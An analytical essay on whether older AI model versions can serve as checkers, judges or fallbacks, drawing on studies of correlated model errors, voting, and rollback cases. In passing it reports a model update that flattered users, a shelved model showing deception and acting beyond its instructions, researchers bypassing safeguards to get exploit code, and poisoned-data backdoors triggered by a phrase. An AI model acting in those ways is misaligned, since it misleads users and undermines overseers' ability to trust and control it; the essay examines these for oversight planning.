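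The objection is correct within its limits, and it gives ecologists a benchmark. Carlson and Satterthwaite used an equation from Doak's paper to calculate how much stability averaging alone would produce if rivers were equal in size and uncorrelated. Pooling five such rivers would cut the coefficient of variation by 55%, and pooling nine would cut it by 67%. The actual reductions over the whole period were much smaller, at 38% for the five Sacramento rivers and 40% for all nine Central Valley rivers.

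Averaging also depends on correlation, so Doak's argument doesn't make response diversity irrelevant. Tilman (1999) distinguishes the portfolio effect from the covariance effect, which comes from species moving together or in opposition. *Environmental heterogeneity modulates the effect of plant diversity on the spatial variability* describes a benefit beyond averaging, which is that a larger number of species is more likely to include the best performers under different conditions. A fishing crew benefits from a steadier catch regardless of which effect produces it.

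Averaging, though, helps AI users less than it helps a fishing crew, which can sell salmon from any river. A patient who gets the wrong dose from one model is no better off because another model gave the next patient the right one. If a developer splits its users between two versions, its total complaints may become steadier, but each user still depends on one version. An older version helps that user only if the system compares the two versions' answers or moves the user to the one that still works.

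### A test for model versions

An older version is therefore a useful hedge against a particular failure if it meets two conditions. It must respond differently from the newer version to whatever goes wrong, and the system must be able to shift work to whichever version still functions. How well a version meets the first condition varies with the failure:

| What goes wrong | Does an older version respond differently? |
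|---|---|
| A new training method introduces a fault | Yes, if the version predates the method |
| Both versions learned the same error from the same data | No |
| The data centre that runs both versions loses power | No |
| Medical guidelines change after the older version's training | Yes, but the older version does worse |
| Attackers find a new way around the safety training | Perhaps, but the older version may be easier to attack |

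A single correlation can't capture all this. Two versions might share nearly all their everyday mistakes and still be a good hedge against the first failure in the table. An outage at one data centre might take down models from different companies, even if they share few everyday mistakes.

Tests on current models support this focus on relevant differences. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured differences among 38 language models in two ways. The first compared the meaning of their answers, and the second used data compression to estimate how differently the models produced their text. Only the second predicted fewer shared wrong answers when the other was held constant. Groups of five models chosen by that measure and deciding by majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar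 ability. The gain is modest, and the tests used exam-style questions, not the sudden faults a developer would want to hedge against.

The second condition depends on the people and software around the models, much as a steady catch depends on what fishing crews do as well as which fish are available. *Seasonal asynchrony and harvest diversification contribute to demersal finfish fisheries stability* analyses 17 years of surveys and catches in Chesapeake Bay. In Maryland, crews caught a wider range of species after seasonal closures, so the catches of different species peaked at different times. But when the bay's most abundant species declined, crews fished less and the harvest became less stable, even though the remaining fish were more evenly spread among species.

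An idle old model has a similar limit. If a developer keeps it on enough hardware for 1% of its customers, only about 1% can switch to it at once, much as the small San Joaquin rivers could add little to the Central Valley total. Someone also has to know that the newer version has failed. A fishing crew knows to change its catch when a fishery closes, but a developer may not notice a fault if the model keeps answering fluently. Comparing its answers with an older version's could reveal the fault, unless the older version makes the same mistake.

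## Can an older version catch a newer one's mistakes?

Suppose an insurer uses a new AI model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim form is complete, and asks an older version the same questions. When the two disagree, an employee looks at the form. The new model is wrong on 4% of questions and the older one on 10%. If their errors were independent, the older model would be right on 90% of the questions the new one gets wrong, so staff would see 90% of the new model's mistakes.

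Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The second model exposes any of the first model's mistakes that it doesn't share. The table applies the formula to 10,000 of the insurer's questions, 400 of which the new model gets wrong.

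| Correlation | Both wrong | New model's mistakes exposed | Disagreements | New model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 360 | 1,320 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 301 | 1,202 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 216 | 184 | 967 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 334 | 66 | 732 | 91% |
| 0.61 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on 3.34% of questions, and the older model exposes only about 16% of the new one's mistakes. The new model is right in about ten of every eleven disagreements. In the last row, which shows the highest correlation possible with these error rates, the older model makes every mistake the new one makes and 600 others.

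Disagreement still helps staff find the newer model's mistakes at a correlation of 0.5. Checking the 732 disputed forms turns up 66 of them, compared with about 29 in the same number of forms picked at random. But staff miss the 334 mistakes on which the models agree. They also can't automate the check by taking the older model's answer in every dispute, because the error rate would then be the older model's 10%.

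Yes-or-no questions are hard for a checker because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts someone to the error. Tieman and Markou therefore split shared error into how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

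*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest data, covering more than 350 models tested on two collections of multiple-choice questions and a set of résumés to match with jobs. In one collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

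Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often in both collections. Models with the same architecture (the design of the network) also did so in the larger collection, where the researchers knew the architectures. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. If that trend continues, models will share a larger proportion of their mistakes as they become more accurate.

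Recent frontier models share many errors on at least one task. In *FinGREAT* (2026), which tests models on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, including 27 that both got wrong. Each model was right on only 8 of the 35 passages that the other misclassified, although they come from different companies. The correlation between their errors was about 0.75. Some passages may have been ambiguous, which would make good models fail on the same ones.

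Gorbett and colleagues measured how many of one model's mistakes a second model exposes. They gave true-or-false claims from five datasets to 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They read each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With this method, the second model exposed about two-fifths of the better one's errors on average. Comparing the models' plain answers worked much less well. On three of the datasets, the median share exposed was between 1% and 16%, partly because the models tended to answer yes. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, so models that think before answering might do better.

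Faulty answer keys can inflate figures like these, because two accurate models will both appear wrong wherever the key is wrong. But that can't be the whole explanation, because errors in the models' plain answers still had a correlation of 0.28 on one of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, which consists of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

A firm can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, each must have made a mistake. After correcting for the tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. The check misses the error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are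 then consistent.

### An older model as judge

A developer can also have an older model mark a newer one's answers. In Kim and colleagues' version of this test, the judge model marked an answer as right if it matched its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

The insurer's two models show why. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 92.7% of questions, so each would give the other a score of 92.7%, although the older model is really right 90% of the time and the new one 96%. The older model scores the new one too low because it marks right answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself.

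Similarity distorts the marks in another way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), removes the agreement expected by chance:

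CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers to questions drawn from a set of 8,707. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, one Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

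An older version that judges its successor is therefore likely to underrate answers beyond its own ability and overrate answers that resemble its own. There is no reason to expect these opposite biases to cancel out, so a developer would need to check the judge against known answers for each new model, as Kim and colleagues recommend. Similar limits apply to the proposal that older, less capable models should monitor newer ones for harmful behaviour.

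A weaker model can still know things that a stronger one doesn't. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, a stronger model learned from data labelled by a weaker one, for 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. Similarly, an older version is useful as a checker only if it is right in some cases where the new one is wrong. But Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

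### Majority votes and the co-failure rate

If one older version is a weak check, a developer might take a majority vote among the new model and several older ones. Suppose the insurer adds a second older version that is also wrong on 10% of questions. If all three models erred independently, the majority would be wrong on only 1.7% of questions, less than half the new model's error rate. But if the two older versions always gave the same answer, they would outvote the new model whenever it disagreed, and the error rate would rise to 10%.

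Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested majority votes on 15 models that were current in mid-2026. Across all 455 possible groups of three, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points on one set of questions. An older version is usually more like the weaker models in the first comparison than the similarly accurate models in the second.

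No vote can produce a right answer that none of the models gave. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which every model in a set is wrong, so any method of choosing among their answers has a maximum accuracy of 1 − β. This includes a router, which is software that picks a model for each request. In the insurer's case, with a correlation of 0.5, β is 3.34%, so even a perfect router could raise accuracy only from 96% to 96.66%. If the errors were independent, it could reach 99.6%. A person who works out a new answer can do better, but only if the models' disagreement prompts them to check the question.

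Chen measured β for groups of up to 67 models from 21 providers:

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | not the same set | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The last two rows use questions from the same science test. When the models are given options to choose from, at least one in a large group will often guess right. Without the options, all the models fail together on about one question in eight. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a set of versions look safer than it would be in ordinary use, where users seldom list possible answers.

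Even when some model has the right answer, it is hard to identify which one. On a mixed set of questions, a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 percentage points. The best of Chen's four routers captured about 9% of that gain, with a margin of error that included zero. One router was a language model that read a description of every model's strengths and chose the strongest model every time.

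Chen proves that the average correlation between pairs of models, which developers and researchers often use to summarise a group, cannot determine β for three or more models. Suppose three versions each get 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong, and each pair has ten mistakes in common. Ten is exactly the number expected if the mistakes were independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. β is 1% if every pair has the same ten in common, because all three versions then get those questions wrong, but it is zero if each pair has a different ten in common.

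On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, less than half the actual 5.2%. Chen attributes the excess to questions that no model answers correctly. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such questions, but the gap grew as Chen added models and also appeared in programming. A developer comparing one new version with one old one can rely on the correlation and the two error rates, but a developer that keeps a dozen versions has to count how often they all fail.

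AI models judging as a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

### A precedent from ordinary software

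N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, tries to make software more reliable through diversity. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs the programs side by side and takes a majority vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat, and ran every program on a million random cases. The students had not communicated, but their programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if the failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

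Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the same kind of entry test as in 1986. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, which is 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

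Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so 131 is only a modest improvement on them. Voting protects well against one member that is much worse than the rest. That could matter to a developer whose newest model has a serious fault, provided that at least two other models work and don't share it.

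Voting could not remove a mistake that many programs shared. Part of the task was to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same cases, so changing the supplier made only a small difference. The agents included successive Claude and GPT versions, but Ron and colleagues grouped the results by agent and language, so we can't tell from them whether an older version would have caught its successor's mistakes.

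*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond a single specification, testing 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On average, a single program had an 88% chance of solving its problem completely. A vote of five programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. No combination beat the best single model. The best pair reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached 98% alone.

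The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how the values were arranged. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how similar two programs' faults are.

Unlike in Kim's and Goel's results, stronger models here failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, perhaps because they avoided the simple bugs that the weaker models shared. The type of task may matter, because a multiple-choice question gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, while a program can go wrong in many ways. So it isn't safe to assume that errors always become more alike as models improve.

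### What versions of one model inherit

Knight and Leveson's students and today's coding agents shared mistakes because some parts of a task mislead almost everyone. Successive versions of one model are also prone to sharing mistakes because a new version inherits much from earlier ones.

Developers can reuse much of the text they trained earlier versions on, and a false statement repeated throughout that text can mislead each new version. A newer release may also have the same base model as the one before it. The base model is the large general model that a developer trains further to make a product. Kim and colleagues found an extreme example in Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model, which builds on the text-only Llama 3.1. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

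Developers can also use an older model to write or grade training examples for a newer one, which may then learn the older model's mistakes along with its skills. This would be a particular problem if the older model were used to check the newer one, because the newer one would have learned to give answers that the older one approves. It is unclear how much this kind of training increases shared errors between released versions. Shared traits can also make one attack work on several versions.

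Models' names are a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined how alike models from the same family are, using 17 models that answer questions about images. Models in the same family had similar data, designs and training methods. Five belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and tended to make the same mistakes. All 17 together carried about as much information as three independent voters. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong.

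Three of the studies report error correlations both within and between families:

| Study | Models and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 15 models, easier mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Bugaud | 17 models, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

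Models from the same family are always more correlated, but models from different families are still far from independent. Gorbett and colleagues calculated how much this difference matters when one model is used to check another. With one kind of probe, choosing the second model from a different family reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models came from the same family.

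On this evidence, a developer loses little by checking a new model with one of its own older versions rather than an equally accurate rival model. But older versions are rarely as accurate as current rivals, and accuracy matters a lot. The probes in Gorbett's study shared fewer errors than the plain answers almost entirely because they made fewer errors. The model families in these studies also include different sizes and variants released together, so they only roughly represent successive versions.

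### Does age make errors more independent?

An older version's errors may have a low correlation with the new one's simply because it makes more of them. Suppose a new model is wrong 4% of the time, and an older model repeats all of those mistakes and adds others, so it can't catch any of the new model's mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 0.61 if the older model's error rate is 10%, 0.41 if it is 20%, and 0.31 if it is 30%. The older model therefore looks more independent as its error rate rises, even though it remains useless for catching the new model's mistakes.

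Kim and colleagues' results suggest that in ordinary use, shared lineage matters more than a difference in accuracy. In their larger collection, a shared company and architecture together add about 14 percentage points to how often two models agree when both are wrong. If a new model is two standard deviations above the average accuracy, a partner one standard deviation less accurate than it would agree with it on wrong answers only about 6 points less often than an equally accurate partner would. This is a rough calculation from a statistical fit to many kinds of model pair, so it can't settle the question for any particular old version.

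A better guide is how often the older version is right when the new model is wrong. Few studies report this for successive versions, and the closest available results vary widely.

A new model version can fail at tasks the older one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models, each within the same model family. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a set of 500 programming tasks, each new version failed 17 to 40 that its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

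Recovering those answers is harder than showing that they exist. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a new model had lost an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence, which can be measured without the older version. For programming tasks, it more often helped to also compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the older model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems out of 164. They also chose the warning sign after seeing the results, which a company using the method on live requests couldn't do.

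Earlier work suggests that the size of the update matters. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates within model families such as Llama and Phi, and found that when the overall improvement was smaller, new models got more questions wrong that their predecessors had answered correctly. For everyday mistakes, the version just before the new one may therefore be a better checker than one from several years ago, even though the older version has less in common with the new one.

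In some tests, an older version could have caught few, if any, of a newer one's mistakes. *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how well models correct themselves when someone points out an error, counts the questions that Llama 3.3 and two newer Llama 4 models got wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at least one of the three missed 14. The overlaps between pairs of models imply that Llama 3.3 missed at least 12 of these, so it was right on at most two questions that either newer model got wrong. The models' errors overlapped much less on other tests. Of the graduate science questions that at least one model missed, all three missed just 7%, and the equivalent figure for multiplication problems was under 1%. This leaves more room for one model to catch another's errors.

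A more recent comparison is just as discouraging. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models engineering problems that a hidden flaw made impossible to solve. In the 24 comparisons where both models gave a usable answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 in 19 and worse in none. The evidence is thin because the problems came from only five designs. But if these results are typical, an older version raises many false alarms and catches no new mistakes.

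A newer version can also be worse than the one before it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined how often models reached answers to science problems through shortcuts instead of sound reasoning. Successive GPT and Gemini versions took fewer shortcuts, but still used them in 13% to 37% of solutions. Claude Opus improved in the same way up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts than 4.7 and was less accurate. Opus 4.7 could have been a valuable check on 4.8 if it solved the problems that 4.8 got wrong, but the overall rates don't show whether it did.

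*ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches automatically for questions that a model fails on, found 16 clusters of failures in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-5.2. Some weaknesses disappeared between versions, while others persisted. An older model can't expose a weakness it shares with the newer one, and where a weakness has disappeared, the older model disagrees when the newer one is right. The older model is useful for catching weaknesses that first appear in the newer one, but average error rates are little guide to how common those are.

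Developers are well placed to test this because they have the old weights and large sets of questions with known answers. They could run both versions on the same questions and publish how many the older one got right and the newer one got wrong. This need not be expensive, since Chen's reported experiments, some with as many as 67 models, cost about $270 in total.

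## Older versions as a fallback

An older version that is too weak to check a newer one may still be able to replace it. As a fallback, it takes over when the developer withdraws the newer version or judges it unsuitable for a request. It only has to do the work well enough, be free of the fault that led to the withdrawal, and be ready in time.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

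OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

| Step | When |
|---|---|
| The update reaches users | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April |
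| OpenAI recognises the fault | By Sunday 27 April |
| OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions | Late on Sunday |
| Traffic moves back to the previous version | From Monday 28 April, over about 24 hours |

OpenAI spread the move over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A better-prepared fallback could have saved most of that day, but it would not have shortened the days before it, when OpenAI was still working out that something was wrong. OpenAI's first remedy, changing the standing instructions, did not need an older version.

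### Where a withdrawal can fail

Developers detect a problem fastest when software already measures it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring found that more of the model's output was triggering content flags.

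Other faults last longer. On 10 January 2026, while adjusting how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering, OpenAI accidentally shortened the reasoning time for the "Extended" setting, which users choose for hard questions. It restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February. The problem was in the setting rather than the model's weights, so switching to an older version would have been a clumsy fix.

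An old model on standby may have only a few chips, too few to take over all the traffic at once. Withdrawing the new model completely frees its chips, but loading the old model onto them takes time. If the developer was running 1,000 copies of the new model and engineers can reload 100 copies an hour, the switch will take about ten hours, during which the developer has to decide whose requests come first. If the old model handles half as many requests per chip, it can carry at most half the load on the same hardware, even after the switch is complete.

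The customer's software may also no longer suit the old model. A firm can't simply switch back if it has rewritten its instructions for the new model or sends it documents too long for the old one. OpenAI tells customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. A sudden withdrawal of the new model leaves no time for that, so customers need to test a fallback in advance and repeat the test when they change their software.

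### A model withdrawn by government order

In the clearest case from 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models against its wishes. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

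Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, wrote that Claude's own apps switched back to Opus 4.8, while other software that requested Fable 5 by name received errors. Firms running that other software could still use Opus 4.8, but they needed their own code to switch to it. Opus 4.8 had probably been handling much of the traffic until three days before the switch, which would have made the change easier than it would be a year after a release.

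The fallback, Opus 4.8, also shared the behaviour that had led to the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was arguing against the order, so it had an interest in showing that the behaviour was ordinary. But if its tests are right, moving users to Opus 4.8 satisfied the order without removing the behaviour.

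Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Customers had gone almost 19 days without the model. Even an older version that took two days to bring back from an archive would cover about nine-tenths of a gap that long.

### Sending single requests to another model

Developers also use fallbacks when nothing is wrong with the newer model except that it is too capable for certain requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content, on every request to its Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out what happens when a classifier blocks one:

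| Subject of the request | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier AI models | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Nowhere; Anthropic blocks them outright |

In Claude's apps this happens automatically unless the user turns it off. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Programmers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves by naming the model that should take over. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first downgraded some requests about advanced AI development without telling users, and that Anthropic agreed to make the change visible after researchers complained.

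The model that takes over is less capable, but not always older. When Fable 5 launched, its flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8. They now go to Opus 5, which apparently wasn't available then. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user with biology as much as Fable 5 could. Lower capability is useful here, but a developer replacing a withdrawn model wants almost the opposite. The best fallback in that case is usually the most capable model without the fault.

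The same model can still do both jobs. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests every day, so Anthropic already has it loaded and connected to the apps. Opus 5 and 5.5 have their own fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic would have to find another model with suitably limited abilities before retiring one that serves as a fallback.

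OpenAI's published examples involve current models. In 2025 it sent parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and later to an updated GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to respond better. In March 2026 it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The mini model was smaller than GPT-5.4 Thinking and about two weeks newer. A small current model can therefore do some of the work people might expect of an older version.

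### When a developer stops a release

A developer that finds a fault before release has no traffic to move back to an older version. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

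OpenAI's customers kept using their existing models. Their software didn't need to change, and OpenAI already had enough chips running those models. Stopping a release is therefore much easier than reversing one, unless the developer has tied the current version's retirement to the new one's launch date. If a model is due to retire on 31 October because its successor should arrive on 1 October, the developer has to be willing to postpone the retirement if the release is stopped. This is a good reason to keep the current version until its successor has been proven in use, but not to keep versions from two years ago.

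### When standby pays

A developer could keep the previous version on standby or store only its weights and restore it when needed. Standby is worth its cost if:

λ(1 − q)(Tc − Th)L > yearly cost of standby

Here λ is the number of withdrawals per year, and q is the chance that the fallback shares the fault. Tc and Th are the hours it takes to restore the old version from an archive and from standby, respectively, and L is the loss per hour without it. The left side multiplies the number of withdrawals per year in which the fallback would work by the hours standby saves and the loss per hour.

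Suppose there is one withdrawal every two years, the fallback shares the fault 40% of the time, an archive takes 48 hours, standby takes one hour, and each hour costs $1 million. The yearly benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 47 × $1 million, or $14.1 million. These values are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to all of them:

| Change to the example | Yearly benefit of standby |
|---|---|
| No change | $14.1 million |
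| One withdrawal every ten years | $2.8 million |
| The fallback shares the fault 90% of the time | $2.4 million |
| Engineers can restore the archive in six hours | $1.5 million |
| Other models in service prevent 90% of the loss | $1.4 million |
| All four changes together | $5,000 |

For a large developer, the fourth change is the most realistic. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost only the difference in value between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. L should therefore measure how much better the standby version is than the best model still running. For a developer with a dozen models in service, that difference may be close to zero. A developer can also improve its archive instead of keeping a version on standby, since a team that practises restoring old models might cut Tc from days to hours.

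The developer might also repair the new version before an archived one is ready. If a repair takes 12 hours, standby saves 11 hours instead of 47, and its yearly benefit in the original example falls to $3.3 million. The formula omits the time taken to detect a fault because that time is the same with or without standby.

Standby also lets a developer act on weaker evidence, an advantage the formula leaves out. Suppose a real fault would cost $20 million if the developer left it in place until engineers confirmed it. With a fallback ready in an hour, switching costs $1 million, so the developer should switch if it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Without standby, switching means a $48 million outage, so the developer would do better to leave the model running even if it were certain of the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had only a few testers' impressions to go on before release,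 and evidence like that is easier to act on when switching back costs little.

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and o4-mini within days of updating them, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days. If four-fifths of withdrawals happen in the first month after a yearly release, one month of standby provides $11.3 million of the $14.1 million benefit of a full year's standby, for a twelfth of the cost. Three cases can't establish that pattern, and developers may be more likely to publicise faults that they fix quickly. But the cases support keeping the previous version ready for the first weeks, when the risk is probably highest and customers' software still works with it.

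### How far back to go

The previous version is usually the best substitute because it is the most capable older model and the one customers used most recently. But it is also the most likely to share a fault with its successor. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by the time of the rollback, each with new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The sycophancy came from one update's post-training, so going back one version removed most of it. A fault in the base model would probably have affected every version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI would have needed a different model.

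Poisoned training data could cause a fault of this kind. An attacker might plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase, and a developer that reuses the documents would pass the weakness on to each new version. Only a version from before the poisoning would be safe, and the developer would need records of each version's training data to identify it.

The standby formula extends to several older versions. Suppose that 60% of faults entered with the newest version, 20% with the one before it, 10% with the one before that, and 10% earlier, and that each version is a weaker substitute than the one after it. The table shows what each version adds if the developer already has the more recent ones on standby.

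| Version on standby | Withdrawals it newly covers | Share of the loss it prevents | Added yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version back | 60% | 100% | $14.1 million |
| Two versions back | 20% | 80% | $3.8 million |
| Three versions back | 10% | 60% | $1.4 million |

Even these figures probably overstate the value of keeping the oldest versions running. If a fault has gone unnoticed through three releases, two more days will usually add little to the harm it has already done, so the developer can wait for an archived copy. The main exception is a weakness that becomes more dangerous once people know about it. If someone publishes the phrase that triggers a poisoned model, attackers could start using it within minutes. The developer could then block the phrase or shut the model down while engineers restore an older version.

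### A rival's model as the fallback

A customer can also fall back on another company's model. This costs little in a normal month, because the customer pays only for the requests it sends and for occasional tests. The rival's current model is often more capable than the original developer's old version, and it keeps working if that developer goes bankrupt or loses its data centres. Buying the same model through another seller doesn't provide this protection. After Fable 5 became unavailable, Anthropic had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as on its own service.

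A rival's model does not protect against a fault that the whole industry shares. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also identify the vulnerabilities from the Fable 5 report. Ordinary mistakes overlap almost as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Switching to a rival also takes more preparation than returning to an older version. The rival's model responds differently to the same instructions, and a hospital, for example, would need a second agreement on patient data. After the June withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how far they had built AI models into their systems and what they needed to do to keep operating.

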